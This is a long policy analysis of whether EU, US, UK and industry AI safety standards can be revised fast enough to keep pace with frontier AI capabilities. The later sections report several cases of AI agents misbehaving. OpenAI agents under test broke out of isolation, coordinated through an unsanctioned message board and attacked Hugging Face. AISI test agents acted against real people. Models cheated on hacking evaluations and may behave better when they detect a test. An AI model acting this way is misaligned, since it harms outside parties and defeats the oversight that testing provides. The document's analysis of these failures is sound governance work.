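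Most of the law's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed to tie their start to when standards and other guidance became available, but lawmakers chose new fixed dates instead, as Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains. These dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the old date. Its preamble cites the late standards as one of the main reasons for the delay.

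| Step | Original date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards delivered | April 2025, later 31 August 2025 | One in July 2026, the rest in development |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates were probably the better choice, because under the Commission's proposal, companies that wanted more time could have gained it by slowing down the committee, in which many of them take part. But the drafters have now seen lawmakers move the date once and may expect them to move it again.

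### One standard so far

The first standard to be adopted was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It went to a formal vote despite the emergency measures, according to the catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced at the end of July that the standard "changes everything", though it did not yet give a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October. The Commission's part therefore took about three months, and the whole process took 41 months from the first request.

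EN 18286 covers how a company organises, documents and controls its work, not how well its AI performs. The risk management standard is closer to the concerns of AI safety, but it is still a draft. The German standards body DIN, which sells the draft from €173.40, lists April 2024 as the start of the project (DIN, 2026). The public enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November 2026, and the committee now has to deal with the comments.

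For companies to have six months with a cited standard before the duties start in December 2027, the Commission has to cite it by early June. If the standard moves at the same pace as EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would need to adopt it by early March. That schedule looks tight for a draft that was still open for comment last month. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it will probably need another extension.

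Outsiders have also found the process hard to follow. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the bodies that write these standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

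### Why the law names an edition

The Commission cited a specific dated edition, EN 18286:2026, rather than whichever edition is current. As with the web accessibility guidelines in US regulations, this keeps a private body from changing the law by publishing a new edition.

The Commission therefore has to assess every new edition before citing it. Its *General FAQ* describes this as a substantive review of whether the standard accurately reflects the law. In its request for AI standards, the Commission also tells CEN and CENELEC to identify exactly any other standard they rely on, and to avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third. Otherwise, a change to the last standard in a chain could alter the meaning of a text the Commission had already approved.

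This makes updates slow even when everyone agrees on them. Suppose CEN and CENELEC publish a stricter edition of EN 18286 in 2029. For the few months until the Commission cites it, a company that switches to the new edition gets no presumption of conformity from it, while a competitor that stays with the 2026 edition keeps the presumption. After citing the new edition, the Commission usually lets the old one count for a while longer so that companies can change their procedures and auditors can learn the new text. If the revision took two years to write and three months to assess, and the old edition then counted for another year, companies could rely on the old edition for more than three years after work on the revision began.

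The European Commission can save some effort by handling standards in batches. For example, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) amended a 2021 list of medical device standards and covered seven subjects at once, from neurosurgical implants to sterilisation.

The EU has faster procedures for dealing with a standard that turns out to be bad. A member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. This stops companies from relying on an unsafe text but does not give them a better one. The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but in July 2026 the preamble to the Omnibus listed these among the things that were late.

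A new edition also does little about products already on sale. Under the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties start can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Old Wi-Fi equipment stayed in use for years under a similar exemption. The Omnibus exemption should matter less for AI that developers redesign every few months, but it gives a company some reason not to change an old design.

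### A code in place of standards

None of the ten areas concerns general-purpose models as such. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not yet requested standards for them by October 2026. If the committee took as long as it did with EN 18286, a standard requested in January 2027 would get its citation in mid-2030.

The code of practice has filled the gap since 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

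Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act still requires a developer that doesn't sign to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

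The code has less legal force than a cited standard. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such a code formally, on the grounds that its limited legal effect made this unnecessary. The Commission now only has to publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Because of the code's weaker legal status, a new version needs no citation or formal decision, so it should be easier to revise than a standard.

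### How the code is meant to stay current

The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage and help with reviews of codes of practice "as appropriate", particularly when relevant standards emerge, but it sets no interval. No revised edition of the safety and security chapter seems to have come out in 2026. When the Commission published a report that October on how to interpret Commitment 8, the commitment still had the same number and three measures as in 2025.

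The code relies much more on making signatories update their own documents. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework, much like the frameworks that developers already had, and a report on each model with systemic risk. The main rules for keeping these current are:

- The signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that it is not being followed.
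- Each update needs a version number, a date and a change log that gives the reasons. The AI Office must get an unredacted copy within five business days of the signatory confirming the update.
- The signatory must update a model report when something seriously weakens its argument that the risks are acceptable, such as an incident, a new capability or a better method of testing.
- For its most capable models on the market, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, for instance if the model hasn't changed.

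If new tools would make a released model much more capable, the developer has to finish the updated report before customers get them. A signatory can still rewrite its thresholds, but the new thresholds have to satisfy the code, and the AI Office can challenge them.

The code also stays current by referring to the "state of the art" instead of naming particular tests. Model evaluations, for example, must be at least state of the art, so a signatory can't keep using a saturated test just because the code once accepted it. The code defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. The Commission's request for harmonised standards uses the same term to mean mature knowledge that engineers accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Much of what evaluators know about frontier AI is still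 experimental, so a standard based on the request's definition would contain little about it.

The drawback is that two signatories can read the same words differently. Commitment 8 requires them to give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This goes further than most developers' own frameworks, which Ziosi and colleagues found were unclear about resources or did not mention them. But the code doesn't specify how much is appropriate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. It came out 15 months after the code and covers one of the chapter's ten commitments.

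### Changing the 10^25 threshold

The strictest duties depend on the Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The Commission must adjust this threshold when necessary, for example because training methods have become more efficient. It does so through a "delegated act", a rule it adopts under powers the law gives it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. California's legislature would have to pass a bill to make the same kind of change.

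The Commission does not seem to have used this power yet, and the Omnibus did not change the threshold. That may be because there are arguments for moving it in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. But there is also a reason to raise it, because developers have more computing power every year and so more models cross the threshold, including some far behind the frontier.

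The Act deals with part of this problem model by model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. It also helps that the Act's threshold is lower than SB 53's. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, but the EU would presume that it had systemic risk.

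### Speed against precision

The code has kept up better than the standards. It arrived ten weeks late rather than more than a year late, it applies to the models that matter most for frontier safety, and it requires developers to revisit their evidence every few months. However, it has kept up mainly by leaving the updating to the companies it is supposed to restrain. Whether that is good enough depends on how well the AI Office can judge the state of the art, and the Office has been able to impose fines for only four months.

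The standards have taken longer to produce than the code, but so far they are no more precise about how much risk is acceptable. The draft standard on risk management requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk without specifying what level is acceptable. Signatories of the code likewise define their own levels of risk and decide which ones they will accept. An auditor can, however, check a company against the numbered clauses of EN 18286 more easily than against a phrase like "state of the art".

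## Could a release cycle keep pace with frontier AI? Proposals and arithmetic

In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI proposed that the United States take a different approach from Europe's by having a federal regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. Whether such a cycle could keep pace with frontier AI depends mainly on how long each revision takes to write and how often one comes out, neither of which ARI specifies.

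### ARI's blueprint

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* seems to be the most detailed proposal of this kind. Developers would still write their own frameworks, which would have to meet a federal minimum. The plan covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The duties also apply to models a company uses only internally.

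Each framework must address five risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that escape human control. For each risk, the developer explains how it tests for the danger, why those tests are good enough, what result would make it act, and when it would notify the government. Congress would write the five risks into law, so the regulator could add a sixth but not simply drop one.

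The regulator would base each revision on developers' published practice, government analysis, independent research and inspection findings. If one developer shows that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator can require it of every developer in the next cycle. ARI sees this as a way to raise the minimum standard over time. It could also discourage developers from demonstrating safeguards they would rather not have to use, although a company that had already paid for one might welcome a rule that makes its competitors pay for it too.

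ARI would let the regulator relax a technical rule as safety research improves, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below that of the previous cycle. Suppose a standard required two separate filters for questions about biological weapons, and a later filter blocked as much on its own as the old pair did. The regulator could then stop requiring a second filter. Somebody would have to measure the margin in both cycles to confirm that it was the same, and ARI does not explain how. The tests will often have changed between cycles, so the regulator would need to run old models on the new tests, as METR did when it revised its time horizons.

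Between revisions, ARI relies partly on quarterly reports in which developers would tell the government how far they had automated their own research. The reports would be modelled on the filings that US companies make to their investors. They should give figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for work AI does autonomously and the share of that work's output that a person examined. If the degree of automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have to file a notice within four business days of discovering the change.

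No other risk is treated this way. If a developer's new model turned out to be much better at hacking, the developer would have to notify the government only at the point set in its own framework, subject to whatever the minimum standards required. Government examiners would also have to report any imminent danger that the standards did not cover, but only if they noticed it.

In an emergency, named senior officials could order a developer to stop training or using a model, add a safeguard, or recall a model from the market. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court decided, but only for a fixed period. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

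Neither 3GPP nor ISO has anything as fast as an emergency order for a danger that does not come from an error in a standard's text. But such an order restrains only a particular developer, and a new rule for everyone would have to wait for the next revision. ARI calls the revision cycle "fixed" without giving its length, and concedes that standards and inspections "work only if frontier capabilities advance at a pace the cycles can match". The scheme, which was still only a proposal in early December, would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would allow three editions on a three-year cycle or nine on a yearly one.

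### Plans from industry and government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

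*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body is modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its founders have not yet explained what it could do to a company that ignored its standards. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and a government agency oversees it.

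The three companies had first wanted federal oversight too. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three to agree on standards among themselves first. In September they were still debating who could join the new body and whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the US government's testing centre. They did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, and some people in the industry worry that the rules will shut out competitors.

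The body does not seem to have launched by early December, and there is no sign yet of how often it would revise its standards. OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". It also supports Appia, a separate effort to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries, which it describes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

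The White House has encouraged voluntary measures. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord there on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to first work out technical practices with developers and others, which could then inform formal standards. If a formal standard then took the usual 18 to 36 months, the practices in it would be at least that old by the time it was published.

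UK AISI does not want to impose requirements on developers, and it could do little to enforce them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power even to make a company share a model. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed this lack of power among ten gaps in British rules, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous activity.

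The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to speed up the start of the formal process. In a pilot that started in 2025, its staff collect comments and write a "zero draft", a preliminary text for a standards body to develop. The subjects include how to document and test AI models. The committee that receives a zero draft must still hold the same ballots, so the pilot probably saves time only in the drafting stage, for which ISO allows 8 to 24 months.

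The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company updates AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents, every quarter, which is the shortest cycle among these efforts. The company also sells insurance for agents, so it gains if customers come to expect certification. AIUC-1 shows that quarterly publication is possible, but it is weak evidence that an international committee could agree every quarter on tests for the most dangerous capabilities. A single company that controls the text can keep to that schedule much more easily than a committee can, and AIUC-1 is mainly for businesses that buy or sell agents.

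OpenAI prefers capability thresholds to fixed dates. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the other AI companies to agree to such limits too. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate that its safeguards were sufficient.

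Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair criticism of limits that OpenAI itself calls "evolving". But a rule that made a developer stop until someone else accepted its evidence would be a real constraint. It also couldn't be late the way a scheduled release can, as long as someone noticed when a model reached the threshold.

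### How old is the rule in force?

The effect of a schedule can be calculated from two intervals. Let L be the number of months between fixing the content of a release and the day the release takes effect, and let T be the number of months between releases. The content is L months old when it takes effect and L + T months old just before the next release replaces it. If a measure of capability doubles every d months, it has grown by a factor of 2^(age/d) since the content was fixed, where age is the content's age in months.

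On 3GPP's timetable, with 24 months from requirements to code and about 18 months between releases, the content of the current release would be 24 to 42 months old. If capability doubles every six months (d = 6), it would have grown by a factor of 16 to 128 in that time. If a body took three months to write a release and issued one every six months, the content would be three to nine months old, and capability would have grown by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8.

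Six months is close to 196 days, METR's doubling time for the time horizon since 2019. For models released since 2023, the figure in version 1.1 is 131 days, or about 4.3 months, though METR's March correction may have lengthened that slightly. The table shows the growth at both rates.

| Schedule | L | T | Age of content (months) | Growth if d = 6 | Growth if d = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP's timetable | 24 | 18 | 24–42 | 16–128 | 48–870 |
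| Yearly | 6 | 12 | 6–18 | 2–8 | 2.6–18 |
| Half-yearly | 3 | 6 | 3–9 | 1.4–2.8 | 1.6–4.3 |
| Quarterly | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5–4.5 | 1.2–1.7 | 1.3–2.1 |

A factor of 870 is not far from what happened. Content that is 42 months old today would date from June 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. METR puts the original GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes, so a committee choosing tests then would have been writing for models that could do a few minutes of a programmer's work. A horizon 870 times as long is about 51 hours. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, but even a 16-hour horizon is about 270 times GPT-4's.

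Writing each release faster helps more than issuing releases more often. If 3GPP halved the interval between releases to nine months, the content in force would be 24 to 33 months old. If it halved the writing time to 12 months instead, the content would be 12 to 30 months old.

The formula also assumes that everyone switches to a new release on the day it takes effect. If the old release stays valid for another G months, as is usual with European harmonised standards, someone can rely on content that is L + T + G months old. A six-month grace period would raise the half-yearly schedule's maximum content age from nine months to 15. At METR's recent rate, growth over 15 months would be a factor of 11, compared with 4.3 over nine months.

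A regulator could also work backwards from the growth it would accept. To keep growth below a factor of two, L + T has to be shorter than the doubling time. At METR's recent rate, that leaves 4.3 months for writing the release and waiting for the next one. The CA/Browser Forum can take a simple change from proposal to published rule in a little over six weeks, so a body that worked at that speed and published quarterly would narrowly miss the target. An ISO committee would miss it by a wide margin, since the ballot alone for a Publicly Available Specification takes eight weeks.

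### What the doubling time leaves out

A time horizon measures the length of tasks, not danger, so a model with a horizon 100 times longer isn't 100 times more dangerous, and a standard written for the earlier model isn't 100 times worse. The formula applies mainly to the parts of a standard that depend on what models can do. A list of test tasks, for example, may be worthless after a few doublings of the horizon. Other parts, such as a duty to keep full logs of every test, are as useful for a model with a horizon of 50 hours as for one with a horizon of three minutes.

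The doubling time may not stay constant. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the length of the tasks models could complete in a set of hacking tests had been doubling "every few months". The doubling had sped up, and recent models had exceeded AISI's earlier trends.

Later posts by UK AISI give reasons for caution about any such figure. When testers let a model use more computing power, it solved harder tasks, and the apparent speed of progress changed too. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Some of the scores used to calculate a doubling time could therefore be too high because of cheating, and others too low because testers gave the model too little computing power.

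A capability measure also doesn't show how well safeguards hold up. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that finds ways around the safeguards on the best-defended systems.

### Jumps ahead of the trend

If a committee expects a capability to grow steadily, for example by doubling every six months, it can choose next year's harder tests in advance, much as the CA/Browser Forum announced three reductions in certificate lifetimes at once. This doesn't work if a model jumps ahead of the trend.

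In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its ability to hack. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at turning known software flaws into working attacks. It was less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws in practice.

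For a rule about exploiting flaws, a seven-month lead has the same effect as making the rule seven months older. Content on the half-yearly schedule would in effect be 10 to 16 months old instead of 3 to 9. With a doubling time of six months, growth would be a factor of 3.2 to 6.3 instead of 1.4 to 2.8. The lead multiplies growth by the same factor, about 2.2, on 3GPP's timetable, but it matters much less for a standard that is already two or three years behind.

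Faster releases shorten the time that the rules are out of date after a jump, but they can't eliminate it. If the jump comes just after the content of one release closes, the first release that can address it takes effect L + T months later, which is four and a half months even on the quarterly schedule.

A standards body could respond to jumps in capability as they happen, but it must first distinguish them from measurement error. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent when METR changed its test tasks, which is equivalent to nearly three months of progress at METR's recent rate. A body that acted on every apparent three-month lead would therefore sometimes be responding to changes in the tasks rather than in the models. A seven-month lead is less likely to be only measurement error, though Epoch AI's review came out about two months after Anthropic announced the model.

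### A sample design

One way to combine these ideas is to split a standard into parts that change at different speeds. Nobody has proposed exactly this design, though parts of it come from several of the cases and proposals.

| Part | What it contains | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Which models and organisations it covers, access for testers, logs, incident reports, isolation of tests from real systems | Once a year, with the content fixed six months ahead |
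| Test annex | Named tests, how to run them, and the results that require stronger safeguards | Every quarter, with the content fixed six weeks ahead |
| Out-of-cycle change | A temporary rule about one danger | Within two weeks of a report that triggers it |

Two kinds of event would trigger a temporary rule outside the regular cycle. One is a capability result in which a model saturates a test in the annex or scores at least six months ahead of the trend. The other is an incident in which a model harms a real system or person, or somebody defeats a required safeguard. The developer or tester would have to report either within four business days, the period ARI suggests for changes in automated research. The rule would lapse after six months unless the body added it to the annex or the core, so it could not linger as TKIP did in Wi-Fi.

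The quarterly annex would take the most work to maintain. METR took ten months to add 73 tasks to its time-horizon suite, or about 22 per quarter, so most tests would have to carry over from one annex to the next. Developers might also object to the amount of testing, as Anthropic's experience with three-month intervals suggests. The annex could limit the burden by applying new tests only to new models.

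### The events of April to July 2026

If this design had been in force at the start of 2026, new annexes would have come out on the first day of each calendar quarter. The body would have finalized the April annex in mid-February, so the annex would probably have missed the leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

The capability trigger could have caught it, because Anthropic knew enough to restrict the model and UK AISI's own tests that spring found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But this is partly hindsight, since a six-month trigger is easy to choose once the lead is known to have been seven months. If the body had also waited for an independent review of the trend, it would have lost about two months.

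A temporary rule would have made little difference to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already limited access. It would have mattered more for other developers. Around the end of April, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its attack simulations. A rule that the body wrote within two weeks could have applied to GPT-5.5 at about that time, whereas the next annex would not have taken effect until July.

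On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The temporary rule from April would still have been in force, so the body could have required Anthropic, before the release, to show an outside tester that those safeguards worked.

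Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates their return to 1 July, 19 days later. ARI complains that the administration blocks releases on "unspecified criteria". No standard could have stopped the government from using a power it already had, but a published rule would have given the department and Anthropic agreed criteria to argue about. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would have lapsed after three days unless the government went to court.

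The design would have done worse in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The test annex would not have helped, because it is meant to find out what models can do, and here the test itself caused the harm.

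The core's rule on isolating tests was meant to prevent this kind of accident, but OpenAI's agents were already supposed to be isolated. OpenAI could have followed the rule as written and still had the same incident. The rule would have needed to require checks, before and during a test, that the isolation worked. A committee writing the core in mid-2025 probably would not have thought of agents passing messages to one another.

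UK AISI had an incident of its own that July, when agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. A standard that applied only to developers would not have covered this incident, because UK AISI is a government body. The sample design would cover it only if its core also included outside testers.

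The incident trigger could not have prevented the first of these events, and since they came so close together, it might not have prevented the next one either. UK AISI's response suggests how fast such a trigger can work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing only around the end of September. A temporary rule could therefore order a pause within two weeks, but a tested remedy would take longer and might well have to wait for the October annex or the next one.

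Coverage is another weak point. Anthropic's McCandlish blamed the 10^26 compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident unregulated, and ARI's plan starts from the same threshold. ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. An incident trigger should not depend on the amount of computation, since a model that has broken into another company's systems has shown that it can do harm.

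In each of these cases, the people who ran the model were best placed to know first, so the speed of an out-of-cycle change would depend on how quickly they reported what had happened. California normally allows 15 days for an incident report. If the standards body then took two weeks to write a temporary rule, the rule would arrive about a month after the event, compared with less than three weeks under the four-day limit. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Developers could adopt those without first agreeing on a release cycle, and the triggers would not work without them.

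## Where the comparison with telecom and internet standards fails

A release cycle calculated to be fast enough could still fail, because frontier AI differs from phones and browsers in ways the calculation leaves out. Some of these differences are smaller than they look, since telecom and internet engineers have also faced unexpected dangers and uncooperative companies.

### Capabilities that appear after training

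3GPP decides that a phone should be able to relay an emergency call, and engineers then build phones that can. The developer of an AI model chooses its training data, size and training method, but finds out only afterwards whether the model can, for example, break into a bank's computers. Some abilities appear even later, when customers connect the model to new tools. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, similarly argues that some properties that matter in an AI product may show only in use.

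A committee therefore can't freeze a list of dangerous capabilities two years ahead and expect it to be complete. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, the legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) expect companies to do better than regulators here, and find it hard to imagine them "being caught off guard" by their own advances. Regulators probably do hear about advances later. But OpenAI did not plan for its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so companies can also be surprised by the technology they develop.

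A committee can still decide in advance how developers must respond to a capability that no model has yet, as the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks already do. Wi-Fi engineers also discovered an unknown property of their own system when cryptographers found the weakness in WEP four years after the standard came out. A discovery like that was a rare emergency for Wi-Fi, but any new frontier model might lead to one. An AI standard could therefore freeze the procedure for adding to its list of capabilities, but it would have to leave the list open.

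### Two kinds of standard

A phone that doesn't meet 3GPP's specifications can't connect to a network, but an AI model works just as well when its developer ignores a safety standard. The developer may also save time and money by ignoring it.

Roberts and Ziosi explain this with a distinction that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal drew in 2001. Some standards, such as telecom compatibility standards or standard contracts, help things or organisations connect. Others deal with externalities, which are effects on outsiders, such as factory pollution or the effect of one country's laws on companies elsewhere. Companies usually adopt connection standards without much persuasion because they benefit directly, but standards for externalities usually need pressure from the law, customers or public opinion.

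Most AI safety standards address externalities, so the internet's success is a weaker precedent than it seems. Each network that adopted the IETF's protocols made them more useful to the next one. A developer that adopts a safety standard gives its rivals no such reason to follow, and may even give them a competitive advantage. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few companies use international AI standards, although some had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. Some interviewees also said they were overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and governments.

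Browser makers solved this problem for web certificates by enforcing the rules, which also protect strangers. They had three advantages: almost everyone used their software, a program could check each certificate, and they could usually refuse a bad one with little harm to themselves.

### Who could be the browser maker for AI?

Governments have the widest reach, because they can regulate a model that a company uses internally and never sells. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) warns that market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other work far removed from a sale. Governments can also act fast, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models within days of a release.

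But a government's power mostly ends at its borders. The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most frontier models. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules in June 2026. Such a coalition could cover more countries, though probably not China.

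Cloud providers rent out the computers that many developers use to train and run their models. They could refuse very large orders from developers without a valid safety certificate. This would work best against smaller developers, since the largest can build their own data centres. A provider can see how much computing power a customer uses, but not what the resulting model can do. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would also have a conflict of interest, because they develop models themselves and have invested in other developers.

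Insurers could charge careful developers less or refuse to cover careless ones. This works well for frequent, moderate losses, because past claims show which precautions help. There are no past claims for an AI catastrophe, and the damage could far exceed what the developer and its insurer could pay, so the premium would reflect only part of the danger. A developer could also go without insurance unless the law required it.

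Large buyers sometimes impose standards on their suppliers, as a supermarket chain can on the farms it buys from. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this would work as well for AI, because general-purpose models have customers in every industry and few of them have that much influence. Cihon suggests using government purchasing as well. A defence ministry or national health service could require certification in its contracts, but a developer could still sell other customers a model that did not meet the standard.

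None of the four has all three of the browser makers' advantages. A government could come closest by requiring certification in law and making cloud providers check for a certificate before they supply large amounts of computing power. That check would be easy to automate, but the certificate's value would depend on the test used to grant it.

### What a passed test can show

When two phones connect, an engineer can see the standard's intended result. Nobody can observe a model's safety in the same way, because a test covers only the situations the testers thought of.

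Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests, chosen at random from the kinds that people send, and it refuses them all. If it would normally answer one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But if users send 100,000 such requests a day, the model could still answer almost 100 of them. People determined to misuse a model also keep looking for a request that works instead of choosing at random. And a model may behave better when it detects a test than it would for a customer.

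Mueller and Yoo argue against regulation in which the government sets a target and lets companies decide how to meet it. They write that this approach suits air pollution, but that AI's risks "often resist simple performance metrics". The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a private standards body that wants to set a pass mark.

Telecom's tests did not show that a product was safe either. A router that used WEP could work with every laptop while a stranger nearby read the traffic. Engineers in other fields also manage without any one test that shows a product is safe. Aircraft makers, for example, combine calculations, safety margins, inspections and lessons from past accidents.

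An AI standard could likewise require several kinds of evidence. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung suggest that a standards body for advanced AI should not let developers treat a completed checklist as proof that a system is safe. They also want each standard to state how much it reduces the worst risks. That would be useful, but there is no record for catastrophic AI risks comparable to the millions of flights on which aviation can base such estimates.

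### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, so they can add a filter overnight or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. The British committee describes these open-weight models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, and lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in British rules.

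Open-weight models pose a particular problem for versioned standards because the version in force on the day of release is the last one that can affect copies people already have. A later version could stop companies from offering the model as a service, but it could not affect people who run the model privately. The developer can publish a corrected model, but a person who wants to misuse the old one has no reason to switch. Built-in safeguards offer limited protection because someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

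Effective dates could even make things worse. If a stricter rule for open-weight models starts in January, a developer has a reason to publish a model's weights in December. Those weights won't expire, unlike the long-lived certificates that website owners could get the day before a shorter limit applied.

Telecom equipment can be hard to recall too, and some factories still use WEP. But an old network puts its owners at risk, along with others, so they have some reason to replace it, whereas someone who keeps an old AI model may intend to do harm with it.

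The problem doesn't affect models that stay on their developers' servers, unless somebody steals the weights. For other models, a standard could treat publishing the weights as a separate step with stricter tests. A developer might first have to offer the model as a service for six months and look for unexpected abilities and misuse. Testers could also try to train the safeguards away before the weights came out. The delay would hold up outside researchers who use open weights to study a model and small companies that use them to run it cheaply. It would also achieve little if developers in other countries published equally capable models without waiting. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models.

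### The people in the room

At 3GPP, phone and network manufacturers work alongside the operators who buy their equipment, and the operators have good reason to object to options that would be expensive to run. Mueller and Yoo expect a similar balance in AI, because chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build on the models want different things. Those differences may create a balance on prices and compatibility, but all of these companies tend to earn more when better models come out sooner, so they have less reason to check one another on safety.

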